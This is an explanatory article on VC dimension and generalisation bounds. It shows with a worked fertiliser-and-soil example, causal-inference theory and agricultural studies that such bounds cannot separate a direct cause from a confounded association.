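# Why VC dimension cannot tell a direct cause from a confounded pattern that fits the same data

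## What does VC dimension measure, and what does its guarantee cover?

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is a number that measures how rich a family of prediction rules is. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis defined it in the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. It belongs to statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule fitted to known examples will also work on new ones, and is mainly used there to calculate how many examples are enough. A rule can predict well without identifying causes, because two quantities can rise and fall together without either affecting the other.

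The basic setting is binary classification, where each example has an input x, such as an email, and a label y, such as 0 for "not spam" or 1 for "spam". A learning method receives some examples and picks a rule h from a fixed collection H, the hypothesis class. The rule's training error is the fraction of those examples that it mislabels. Its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same distribution D that produced the training data. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) say a rule generalises well when these two numbers are close, even if both are large. By this definition, a rule that mislabels 40% of the training examples and 40% of new ones generalises well.

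Nobody can compute the true error directly, because D is unknown. The training error is easy to compute, but it tends to understate the true error because the method chose h for its fit to those examples. The size of the understatement depends on the class H. If H contains a rule for every possible pattern of labels, some rule will fit the data perfectly even when the labels are random, so a perfect fit is not evidence of low true error.

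### Shattering

A hypothesis class *shatters* a set of k points if, for each of the 2ᵏ ways to label those points with 0s and 1s, some rule in the class produces that labeling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. For the VC dimension to be at least k, the class needs to shatter only one set of k points, not every such set.

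Thresholds on a line are rules of the form "label 1 if x is greater than a, otherwise 0", with one rule for each number a. A single point at 5 gets the label 1 from the threshold a = 4 and the label 0 from a = 6, so thresholds shatter it. With points at 3 and 5, labeling the smaller 1 and the larger 0 is impossible, because a would have to be both less than 3 and at least 5. The same is true of any two points, so the VC dimension is 1, even though there are infinitely many thresholds.

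For straight lines in the plane, where either side of the line may carry the label 1, the VC dimension is 3. Lines can produce all eight labelings of three points at the corners of a triangle, because a line can separate any one corner from the other two or leave all three on one side. Lines cannot produce every labeling of any set of four points. If one point lies inside or on the edge of the triangle formed by the others, no line gives 0 to that point and 1 to the rest. Otherwise the four points form a quadrilateral, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, because the diagonals cross. In n dimensions, the flat boundaries that generalise straight lines have VC dimension n + 1 (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989, *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*).

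VC dimension can exceed the number of adjustable parameters. Rules that label a number by the sign of a sine wave have one parameter, the frequency, but their VC dimension is infinite, because however large n is, some set of n numbers can be labeled in every possible way by changing the frequency.

A finite VC dimension matters because it limits how many ways a class can label a large set of points. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) different labelings of n points, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. On 100 points, a class of VC dimension 3 can produce at most 166,751 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labelings. If a class this limited contains a rule that fits 100 observed labels, coincidence is a poor explanation for the fit.

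### The classic sample bound

Blumer and colleagues turned this reasoning into a sample size. In the form that Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, the result applies when the class H contains the true rule f, the one that generates the labels, and it asks for

m ≥ (C · VCdim(H) / ε) · log(1/(δε))

examples. Here m is the number of training examples and C is a fixed constant. The tolerance ε is the largest true error one is willing to accept. The samples themselves are random, and δ is the permitted probability of drawing one so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails. With this many examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, *every* rule in H that agrees with all the training labels has true error at most ε. It makes no difference which of the agreeing rules the learning method happens to pick, or why.

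An example from Blumer and colleagues shows where such a guarantee comes from. Suppose "medium build", for men, means a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0", which forms a rectangle on a chart of weight against height. A learner who does not know the rectangle's edges sees a random sample of men, each marked as medium build or not, and guesses the smallest rectangle that contains all the medium-build men in the sample. This guess always lies inside the true rectangle, so it is wrong only about men who fall inside the true rectangle but outside the guessed one.

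We can draw four strips along the inner edges of the true rectangle, each holding a fraction ε/4 of the male population. If the sample includes at least one man from each strip, the guess extends into all four, and the gap holds at most ε of the population. The chance that m independent draws all miss a given strip is at most (1 − ε/4)ᵐ. The chance that they miss at least one of the four is at most four times that, which falls below δ once m reaches (4/ε) · ln(4/δ). For an error of 5% and a failure probability of 5%, a sample of 351 men is enough.

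Rectangles have VC dimension 4, so the general theorem also applies to them. Blumer and colleagues give the required number of examples as the larger of two quantities: (4/ε) · log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) · log₂(13/ε), where d is the VC dimension. With ε and δ both still at 5%, this comes to 5,135 men, nearly fifteen times as many. The number is larger because the formula has to work for any class and any method that fits the data. The formula is still right about how the requirement grows. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) summarises the current position: when the class contains the true rule, the best possible method needs a number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, which removes a logarithmic factor from the older bound, and no method can do better in general. If d is infinite, no finite sample size works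 for all distributions.

The rectangle argument also shows the theorem's central assumption, which is that the error is measured on the same male population that supplied the sample. The sample is likely to include men from each strip because each strip holds a known share of the population, and the remaining gap adds little error because it holds only a small share of that same population. Suppose the learner then applied the guess to a regiment that admits only men over 5'11". The strip just below six feet holds few men in the general population, but it could contain most of the regiment's medium-build men, and the calculation would put no limit on the errors among them.

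The guarantee requires training and future examples to be drawn independently from the same distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain that this distribution can be anything and the learner need not know it, but it must stay fixed. They give drug discovery as a case where independence fails, because chemists choose by hand which compounds to test, so the labeled compounds are not a random sample. The theorem holds for any distribution, but its guarantee does not carry over from the training distribution to a different one.

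### A worked number for noisy labels

Real labels seldom follow a rule exactly. Two plots of land given the same treatment may have different yields, and then no rule has zero error. With noisy labels, the number of examples needed to keep a rule's training error within ε of its true error grows like 1/ε², instead of 1/ε as in the noiseless case. Ben-David and colleagues give the optimal rate as (d + log(1/δ))/ε².

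For example, if the input is a single bit, there are exactly four functions from {0,1} to {0,1}: always answer 0, always answer 1, copy the input, and flip the input. Together they produce all four labelings of the two possible inputs, so this class of functions shatters {0,1} and has VC dimension 2. The dimension cannot be higher because there are only two points to label.

Take one of the four functions, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Each example is then like the toss of a biased coin that lands heads when the function is wrong. A standard inequality for averages of independent tosses puts the probability that its training error and true error differ by ε or more at no more than 2·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of examples. The learner will choose after looking, however, so the statement has to hold for all four functions at once. The chance that at least one of four things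 goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, a step known as the union bound, and this gives 2·4·exp(−2nε²). Setting the expression equal to δ and solving for ε produces

ε = √( ln(2·4/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(160) is about 5.08. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0159. So with probability at least 95%, all four functions have a true error within about 0.016 of their training error. If "copy the input" mislabels 30% of the training examples, its true error lies between roughly 28.4% and 31.6%.

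Choosing among the four functions widens the margin only slightly, from 0.0136 for a single function fixed in advance to 0.016. The number of examples matters more, since with 100 instead of 10,000 the margin grows tenfold, to 0.16. The general formula that von Luxburg and Schölkopf derive for infinite classes counts labelings instead of functions. It would give this class a margin of 0.045 with 10,000 examples, so counting functions directly works better for a small finite class.

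### Finer measures, and the trouble with large networks

VC dimension depends only on the class of rules, which makes it a worst-case measure. Rademacher complexity also depends on the inputs. To estimate it, we attach a random label, +1 or −1, to each input in a sample, find the rule in the class that agrees best with these labels, and average the agreement over many samples and labelings. A class that cannot fit random labels on typical inputs has low Rademacher complexity even if it could shatter some contrived set, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf note that the resulting bounds tend to be much sharper.

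PAC-Bayes bounds allow different rules in a class to have different margins. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", after the roles of δ and ε.) Before seeing the data, the learner divides a total weight of 1 among the rules, and each rule's margin depends on its weight π(h). In the simplest version, the true error exceeds the training error by at most √((ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)). For the four functions above, equal weights give every function a margin of 0.0148. Putting 0.97 on "copy the input" and 0.01 on each of the others reduces the margin for "copy the input" to 0.0123 and increases the others to 0.0195. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that such bounds depend on which hypotheses are likely, not merely on how many there are.

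Large neural networks show why the refinements were needed. For networks built from piecewise-linear units, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) places the VC dimension between constant multiples of W·L·log(W/L) and W·L·log W, where W is the number of parameters and L the number of layers. Networks used in practice often have far more parameters than training examples, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, observes that a VC bound is informative only when there are at least about as many examples as parameters. With fewer examples, the bound is vacuous because it limits the error only to some value above 100%.

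Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The best known upper bounds on the networks' VC dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million, yet the networks misclassified less than 2% of test images. PAC-Bayes bounds on the error of slightly randomised versions of the same networks ranged from 16% to 22%, which is loose but informative.

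Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network with a single hidden layer of 600 units on random labels. It reached 0.7% training error but, inevitably, about 51% test error. The identical network trained on real labels had the same VC dimension but only 1.8% test error. The PAC-Bayes bound differed between the two, at 16% for the real labels and a vacuous 135% for the random ones.

Such certificates have improved since. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports an error bound of 8.8% for an image classifier with 4.2 million parameters. The classifier's test error is 0.8%, and an older type of bound gives 947%. For large language models, however, *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes VC bounds, Rademacher bounds and many standard PAC-Bayes bounds as often vacuous. These bounds are loose even when the training and test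 data come from the same source. The finer measures tighten the estimate of error on that source, and Zhao lists distribution shift among the problems that the classical bounds don't address.

### Words for causes and changes

A falling barometer predicts storms well but has no effect on them. This example can illustrate most of the terms needed to discuss causes.

A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Air pressure is a confounder of barometer readings and storms, because low pressure both lowers the reading and brings storms.

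A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The graph for this example has arrows from air pressure to the reading and to storms, but none between the reading and storms.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Pushing the needle to "low" by hand intervenes on the reading and deletes the graph's arrow from air pressure to the reading.

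*Do-notation* distinguishes observing a value from setting it. P(storm | reading = low) is the probability of a storm when the barometer happens to read low, which is high. P(storm | do(reading = low)) is the probability of a storm after someone has pushed the needle to low, which is the ordinary frequency of storms.

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a classifier of cat and dog photographs that is trained on images whose top-left pixel is always red, and is then used on images where that pixel is yellow. The rule "tell cats from dogs, but swap the answers if the pixel is yellow" classifies every training image correctly but gets every later image wrong.

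An intervention can cause a distribution shift. Once people start pushing a barometer's needle, low readings and storms no longer occur together, even though the weather has not changed. The rule "predict a storm when the reading is low" still has a small true error on an untouched barometer, but the sample bound limits only that error.

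## Why do a direct cause and a hidden common cause receive the same guarantee?

Suppose a survey records whether each plot of land was fertilised and whether its yield was high, and most of the high yields are on fertilised plots. Fertiliser may raise the yield. Or good soil may produce the high yields, and farmers may happen to put most of their fertiliser on good soil. An example with invented numbers shows that the two explanations can give every possible record exactly the same probability.

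### The direct case and the confounded case

In the *direct case*, farmers fertilise half the plots and choose them without regard to anything else that affects yield. A plot has a high yield with probability 0.8 if fertilised and 0.2 if not.

In the *confounded case*, fertiliser has no effect on yield. Half the plots have rich soil and half have poor soil. Farmers fertilise a rich plot with probability 0.9 and a poor plot with probability 0.1. The yield is high with probability 0.875 on rich soil and 0.125 on poor soil, whether or not the plot is fertilised. The survey does not record soil type.

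A confounded plot can have both fertiliser and a high yield in two ways. It may have rich soil, which contributes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.875 = 0.39375, or poor soil, which contributes 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.00625. The sum is 0.4, and in the direct case the same combination has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The other combinations match as well:

| Fertiliser | Yield | Direct case | Confounded case (rich + poor) |
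|---|---|---|---|
| yes | high | 0.4 | 0.39375 + 0.00625 = 0.4 |
| yes | low | 0.1 | 0.05625 + 0.04375 = 0.1 |
| no | high | 0.1 | 0.04375 + 0.05625 = 0.1 |
| no | low | 0.4 | 0.00625 + 0.39375 = 0.4 |

The table would also be the same if farmers fertilised every rich plot and no poor ones, and the probability of a high yield were 0.8 on rich soil and 0.2 on poor soil.

The rule "fertiliser means high yield" is the "copy the input" function from the earlier four-function example. It is wrong about fertilised plots with low yields and unfertilised plots with high yields, so its error rate is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 in both cases. With 10,000 plots, the margin of 0.016 derived earlier also applies in both cases.

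The two cases differ if an agricultural agency decides which plots get fertiliser by tossing a coin for each one. In the direct case, the rule is still wrong 20% of the time. In the confounded case, the coin toss doesn't depend on the soil, so half the fertilised plots and half the unfertilised plots have rich soil. Each group then has high yields half the time, and the rule is wrong 50% of the time.

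Farmers could also change which plots they fertilise. If a subsidy for poor land leads them to fertilise poor plots with probability 0.9 and rich ones with probability 0.1, a tenth of the fertilised plots are rich. High yields then occur on 0.1 × 0.875 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 20% of the fertilised plots and 80% of the unfertilised ones. The rule now errs 80% of the time, so predicting the opposite would be more accurate. In the direct case, the rule still errs 20% of the time because soil doesn't affect yield.

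If farmers fertilise rich plots with probability a and poor plots with probability 1 − a, the rule's error in the confounded case is 0.875 − 0.75a. In the three situations, a is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so the error is 20%, 50% and 80%. The survey data were collected where a is 0.9, and the VC bound limits the error for that value of a.

### Why every capacity measure comes out the same

Soil, farmers and yields play no part in calculating the VC dimension of the four functions, so it is 2 in both cases.

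Finer measures that use the data also cannot distinguish a direct cause from a hidden common cause. Rademacher complexity cannot separate them because half the plots have fertiliser in both cases, and a PAC-Bayes bound cannot because the training error follows the same distribution in both.

The argument extends to any number computed from the hypothesis class and the sample. In both cases the sample consists of independent draws from the same table of four probabilities, so samples of a given size have the same distribution, and so does anything computed from them. If a measure exceeds some threshold 3% of the time in the direct case, it also does so 3% of the time in the confounded case. The measure could be the size of a trained network's weights or the number of steps that training took. Two surveys may give different values, but only because samples vary by chance.

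The argument depends on the survey not recording soil. A soil column would expand the table from four rows to eight, and the two cases would no longer match, because rich plots in the confounded case do equally well with and without fertiliser.

The rule "fertiliser means high yield" receives the same bound whether fertiliser raises yields directly or a hidden common cause such as soil explains the pattern, because the class of rules, the rule and the distribution of the data are all the same. The two cases differ only in how the world produces the yields. VC dimension is a property of a class of rules. A single rule, considered as a class of its own, can label any set of points in only one way, so it has VC dimension 0 whatever it predicts. Tamim (2026), who also uses fertiliser and soil as an illustration in *Causal Direction from Convergence Time*, writes that VC dimension "treats a model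 capturing X → Y through a direct mechanism identically" to one that captures the pattern through a hidden confounder. This wording, like many descriptions of the problem, implies that VC dimension grades individual models, and it suggests a comparison between two predictive models when the example contains only one.

### Why more data does not help

The same reasoning limits every method of estimating the effect of fertiliser, including methods that don't use VC theory. The effect is P(high yield | do(fertiliser)) − P(high yield | do(no fertiliser)), which equals 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the direct case and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the confounded case.

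Let T be any estimate of the effect computed from the survey. No number is less than 0.3 away from both 0 and 0.6, so T always misses at least one of the two true effects by 0.3 or more. The probability that T misses 0.6 by at least 0.3 and the probability that it misses 0 by at least 0.3 therefore add up to at least 1. Since T has the same distribution in both cases, these are the probabilities of a large error in the direct case and in the confounded case, and at least one of them must be one half or more. The argument holds for any number of plots, so surveying ten million plots instead of ten does not lower this bound.

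Statisticians call this Le Cam's two-point method. Han (2021), in *Lecture 7*, gives a general version. Suppose that, whatever answer one gives, its losses in two possible situations add up to at least Δ. Then for any method, the larger of its two expected losses is at least

(Δ/2) · (1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of the data. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In ordinary problems the two distributions differ slightly, and TV approaches 1 as the sample grows, so the bound fades away. For the survey, TV is 0 at every sample size and Δ is 0.6, so the expected error is at least 0.3 in one of the cases. A method that ignores the data and always answers 0.3 achieves this limit exactly.

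Han uses a similar construction for estimating an average when some fraction ε of the data may be corrupt. Two populations with different averages can produce identical data if each is corrupted in a suitable way, so a squared error of order ε² remains no matter how much data is collected.

A Bayesian who starts with even odds on the direct and confounded cases can't tell them apart either. Every survey is equally probable in both cases, so the odds are still even after the last plot.

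The survey does put bounds on the effect of fertiliser. Fertilised plots with high yields make up 0.4 of all plots. If farmers fertilised the other half too, it would add between 0 and 0.5, so P(high yield | do(fertiliser)) lies between 0.4 and 0.9. By the same reasoning, P(high yield | do(no fertiliser)) lies between 0.1 and 0.6. The effect therefore lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) credits Manski (1990) with bounds of this type, which use only the extreme values that an outcome can take.

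With yes-or-no outcomes, this interval always has width 1. A larger survey gives more precise estimates of its ends but does not narrow it. Some causal model fits the table at each end, so applying the two-point argument to −0.2 and 0.8 raises the unavoidable error from 0.3, the value for the original pair of cases, to 0.5.

### Held-out data and simpler rules

Cross-validation is the usual check on whether a rule has merely memorised its examples. The analyst splits the sample into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, measures the error on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set. Memorisation shows up as a high error on the held-out part. But all ten parts come from farmers with the same habits, so "fertiliser means high yield" errs about 20% of the time on each of them in both cases. A new survey the following year would give the same result if the farmers' habits had not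 changed.

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for systems of yes-or-no variables. They measure a model's interventional risk as the share of questions about interventions that it answers wrongly. For any learning method that uses only observational data, the worst-case expected risk is at least half the largest disagreement about interventions between any two models that fit the observed data perfectly. Unlike in the farm example, the ambiguity arises because some combinations of causes never occur in passive data, so the data don't determine what would happen if someone produced them. The resulting risk does not shrink to zero as the sample grows, and held-out data of the same kind cannot reveal it.

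The researchers also ran an experiment on images of three handwritten digits in which ink hue was correlated with digit size. Convolutional networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels for 26% of the edits, the same rate at which hue-based labels differ from them. Testing on unedited images could not have revealed this, because shape and hue gave the same answer on all of them.

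Preferring simple rules is another standard protection against overfitting. In *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, Vapnik gives the VC version of Occam's razor, which is to explain the facts with a function from the set with the smallest VC dimension. In practice, the learner weighs the training error against the size of the class. In the survey, the two constant rules, "always high" and "always low", form a class of VC dimension 1 and err half the time. Allowing all four functions raises the VC dimension to 2 and reduces the training error to about 20%. With 10,000 plots, the finite-class margin rises only from 0.0148 to 0.0159. The drop in error far outweighs this increase, so the learner uses the larger class and picks "fertiliser means high yield", whether the data come from a direct cause or a hidden common cause.

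Applying the razor to the causal explanations instead of the prediction rules does not reliably identify the true one. The direct explanation needs three numbers: the share of fertilised plots and the chance of a high yield with and without fertiliser. The confounded explanation needs five: the share of plots with rich soil, and the chances of fertiliser and of a high yield on plots with and without rich soil. A preference for fewer numbers therefore always selects the direct explanation, even when it is false. Tamim makes the same point about education and income when family wealth drives both, where the shortest description of the data is a direct link from education to income. If direct causes are more common than hidden common causes in some field, preferring the direct explanation could work well there, but knowledge of how common they are has to come from somewhere other than the survey.

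### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves how general the problem is. Its result concerns structural causal models. In such a model, an equation determines each observed variable's value from its direct causes and some background factors, and the background factors follow a probability distribution. Both farm cases are models of this kind.

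Every structural causal model can be used to answer three kinds of question, which form the hierarchy named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Questions about association are about what to expect after seeing something, such as the chance of a high yield on a plot that has fertiliser. Questions about intervention are about what happens if someone acts, such as by fertilising every plot. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a plot that had fertiliser and a high yield would have done as well without the fertiliser.

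A higher layer *collapses* to a lower one for a given structural causal model if every model with the same answers at the lower layer also has the same answers at the higher one. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that, for almost all structural causal models, no layer collapses to a lower one.

"Almost all" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over models has zero probability of having a collapse. Models with a collapse still exist. For example, if a coin toss fixes X and Y always equals X, observations and experiments are enough to answer every counterfactual question about X and Y.

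All the exceptions, however, concern the step from experiments to counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues show that interventions never collapse to associations, meaning that every model has a counterpart with exactly the same observational distribution but a different answer to some question about an intervention. Ibeling and Icard (2021) state this as a separate proposition in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. The word "almost" is therefore unnecessary for a question such as whether fertiliser works.

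The proof uses a hidden common cause, like the soil. If the observed variables depend on one another, one can build a second model in which a single hidden variable causes them all and none affects another. With the right probabilities, this model reproduces the original distribution exactly, but intervening on one observed variable does not change the others.

If the variables are independent, the proof works in the other direction and constructs a case with an effect but no correlation in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with a medical treatment. Each patient is described by two hidden coin tosses. Patients get the treatment when their coins match, and they recover when their first coin is heads. Treatment and recovery are then uncorrelated, as they would be if the treatment were useless. Now suppose that the treatment also cures patients whose first coin is tails and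 whose second is heads. These patients never get the treatment because their coins do not match, so the records stay the same. But if a hospital treated everyone, the recovery rate would rise from one half to three quarters.

Hidden causes can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In another of their examples, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug helps them but harms everyone else. Physicians prescribe it mostly to patients with a symptom that only resistant people develop, which raises the survival rate of the treated group.

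In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) measures how much information the observations leave out. Ten variables can be arranged in a tree so that a fair coin sets the variable at the root and every other variable copies its parent. An observer then sees ten 0s half the time and ten 1s the other half, whichever tree it is. There are a billion possible trees, and the effects of interventions differ between them, because setting a variable to 0 also sets its descendants to 0 but doesn't affect the other variables.

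A denser construction has one root and two layers of ten variables each, with 100 possible links between the layers. If the links are chosen at random, a learner that only observes has at most a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of getting all the intervention answers right, regardless of sample size. Ten well-chosen interventions are enough to find every link if each one reveals the exact distribution it produces. The perfect copying makes these examples extreme. Emadi finds that the missing information shrinks to a fixed number of bits when background factors are independent, every combination of values can occur, and the causal graph is known.

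Learning about causes from passive data is still possible, but it requires assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as ruling it out altogether. If the person running the survey assumes that nothing influences both fertiliser use and yield, then the confounded case is ruled out and the effect must be 0.6. Researchers call an effect *identified* when the observational distribution and the assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. When identification fails, as *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) explains, two models satisfy all the assumptions and produce the same observational distribution but imply different effects.

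Ibeling and Icard mention one set of assumptions strong enough to recover a whole model from observations: no hidden common causes, linear equations, and noise that does not follow a normal distribution. But the survey looks the same whether or not soil is a hidden common cause, so the assumption that it is not has to rest on other knowledge. More generally, Jakobsen (2021) argues in *Causality and Generalizability* that nobody can infer causal effects from observational data without accepting some unfalsifiable causal assumptions.

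### The learning theorist's reply

A learning theorist can accept this argument and still find no fault in the VC bound. In both farm cases, the bound correctly predicts an error of about 20% on new plots from the same source, and it was not meant to estimate the effect of fertiliser.

Vapnik's own account of the theory supports this reply. The slides of *Problems of Empirical Inference Science* contrast the aim of classical statistics, which is to *identify* the unknown function behind the data, with the aim of VC theory, which is to *imitate* it. Identification requires getting the function's parameters nearly right, whereas imitation requires choosing a rule whose error is nearly the lowest that any rule in the class can achieve. "Fertiliser means high yield" is as good an imitation as the four functions allow in both cases, although it describes a real mechanism in only one of them. In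 Vapnik's later slides, *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning* (2020), the main question of learning theory is when one can minimise expected loss using independent examples from one unknown distribution. That question does not involve interventions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) likewise places supervised learning, which fits rules to labelled examples, at the level of association.

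The bound also applies to interventions if the examples come from one, because it holds for any fixed distribution, including the one the agency creates by tossing coins. On plots chosen this way, the rule's true error is 20% in the direct case and 50% in the confounded case, so a margin of just under 15 percentage points is enough to separate them. By the formula for four functions, the agency needs 113 plots to get that margin at 95% confidence.

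The reply seems right. Whether this kind of theory "certifies the wrong quantity", as Tamim objects, depends on what the user needs to know. The bound for the survey covers what a grain buyer needs in order to forecast next year's harvest from records of fertiliser use. It does not supply the effect of fertiliser, which an agency needs to know when deciding whether to subsidise it.

The confounded rule is still the buyer's best rule based on fertiliser alone, with an error rate of 20%. A buyer who discovered that fertiliser has no effect, and so ignored it, would be wrong half the time. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (2026) notes that prediction can exploit any association with the outcome, causal or not. Fertiliser is useful to the buyer as a sign of rich soil. If the buyer could look up the soil directly, predicting high yields on rich plots would reduce the error to 12.5%, and the fertiliser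 records would add nothing.

If farmers' habits drift, the rule still beats a constant guess as long as they are more likely to fertilise rich plots than poor ones. Its error rate is 0.875 − 0.75a, which is already 42.5% at a = 0.6. The buyer can also spoil the rule by acting on it. If the buyer pays more in advance for fertilised plots, farmers have a reason to fertilise poor land too, and fertiliser stops being a sign of good soil.

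## How does soil type mislead studies of fertiliser and crop yield?

Farmers in western Kenya put more fertiliser on better soil, like the farmers in the invented survey. For *The effect of soil quality on fertilizer use rates among smallholder farmers* (2009), Marenya and Barrett surveyed 260 households and took soil samples from their 445 maize plots. They measured soil carbon, a marker of the organic matter that keeps soil fertile. Plots with less than 2.7% carbon received an average of 3.38 kg of nitrogen per hectare, and plots with more received 7.95 kg. Expected maize yields also rose with soil carbon, so a study that left carbon out could attribute part of the soil's effect to fertiliser.

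The farmers had a good reason for this choice, since by Marenya and Barrett's estimates an extra kilogram of nitrogen earns little on soil with low carbon. Households with richer soil also had more access to institutional credit (21% against 13%), which would help them buy fertiliser whatever their soil. But the difference in fertiliser use did not disappear when the researchers accounted for such household characteristics.

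Soil also affects yield through the nutrients it already holds. *Within-farm soil fertility gradients affect response of maize to fertilizer application* reports trials in western Kenya in which yield differences between fields of the same farm disappeared when the crop received nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. A survey that recorded only purchased fertiliser would miss the nutrients already in the soil.

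Soil type can also mislead these studies through its effect on water. Adeniyi, Xia and colleagues explain in *Dynamic vegetation-soil-water feedbacks as an under-recognised source of structural uncertainty* that soil texture and depth determine how much water plants can draw on. A shallow soil that dries out quickly lowers the yield directly. It may also lower fertiliser use, because a farmer who has seen crops wither in a field has less reason to spend money on it.

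The resulting error can go in either direction, so a researcher who knows that soil is a confounder still can't assume that the survey figure is too high. If farmers put more fertiliser on their worst fields, a survey will make it look less effective than it is. *Yield Response of Dryland Cereals to Fertilizer on Smallholder Farms in Mali* reports that a simple analysis of farm data showed almost no effect of nitrogen on yields. Once the analysis accounted for the fact that farmers don't choose fertiliser use at random, the estimated response rose into the range that other studies report.

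### When soil changes the effect itself

Besides acting as a confounder, soil can change how much fertiliser raises yield, which statisticians call *effect modification*. In Zambia, the average response ranges from zero to 5.7 kg of maize per kilogram of fertiliser, depending on the soil's acidity, organic matter and texture, according to *Understanding Fertilizer Effectiveness and Adoption on Maize in Zambia*. Marenya and Barrett (2009) found in *State-conditional Fertilizer Yield Response on Western Kenyan Farms* that fertiliser was profitable on average, but that degraded soil made it unprofitable on about a third of the plots.

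Suppose half the plots in one region have the most responsive Zambian soil and half have the least responsive. Each kilogram of fertiliser then adds an average of 2.85 kg of maize. In a second region, where only a tenth of the plots have the responsive soil, it adds 0.57 kg. A perfect experiment in the first region would measure the effect there correctly, but its result would be five times too high for the second. This error comes from a real difference in effect between the regions, not from confounding.

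Confounding gives a wrong answer even in the region where the researchers collected the data, and it can do so without effect modification, as in the worked example.

A predictive model may fail in a new region because farmers there match fertiliser to soil differently or because the soils respond differently, and the failure alone does not show which explanation is right. An experiment in the original region helps to separate the two. If it confirms the effect that the survey suggested there, confounding probably did not cause the failure.

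Researchers can use soil measurements to remove confounding by soil type, by comparing fertilised and unfertilised plots on the same soil. To predict fertiliser's effect in a new region, they estimate the effect separately for each soil type and weight the estimates by the new region's mix of soils. This prediction assumes that nothing else that changes the effect, such as rainfall, differs between the regions.

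### Fisher's answer at Rothamsted

Agricultural researchers met confounding in experiments long before they met it in surveys. In 1843 John Lawes and Henry Gilbert began testing fertilisers on wheat in Broadbalk field at Rothamsted, an estate north of London, giving each combination of fertilisers its own long strip of land. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who came to Rothamsted in 1919 to analyse the records, saw that a difference in yield between two strips could come from the fertiliser or the soil. Webster and Lark (2018), in *Analysis of variance in soil research*, note that all the plots for each treatment lay in one strip, so adding plots within the strip could not separate the two effects.

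The soil differences were large even on land that looked uniform. Fisher (1932), in *Principles of Plot Experimentation in Relation to the Statistical Interpretation*, describes an acre of wheat that researchers at Rothamsted chose because it looked uniform. They treated the whole acre identically and harvested it in 500 small plots. After they smoothed out very local fluctuations, yields still ranged from about 27 bushels per acre in the poorest areas to 37 in the best, and neighbouring plots tended to have similar yields.

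Fisher's remedy was to assign treatments to plots at random. Imagine eight plots, four on rich soil that yield 4 tonnes per hectare and four on poor soil that yield 2 tonnes, and a fertiliser that does nothing. A farmer who fertilises the four rich plots will see an apparent gain of 2 tonnes. If a lottery picks the four plots instead, there are 70 equally likely draws:

| Rich plots among the four fertilised | Number of draws | Apparent gain (tonnes per hectare) |
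|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | +2 |
| 3 | 16 | +1 |
| 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 |

The lottery gives rich and poor plots the same chance of getting fertiliser, regardless of soil. In the causal graph, the draw replaces the arrow from soil to fertiliser. Every draw that favours the fertilised group has a mirror image that favours the other group, so the average apparent gain is zero, which is the true effect. If the fertiliser added one tonne to every plot's yield, each figure in the last column would rise by one, and so would the average. The same holds for drainage, shade, pests and any other unrecorded factor.

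But an experimenter uses only one of the 70 possible assignments, and in 34 of them soil alone produces an apparent gain or loss of at least a tonne. Random assignment removes the systematic error but not this noise.

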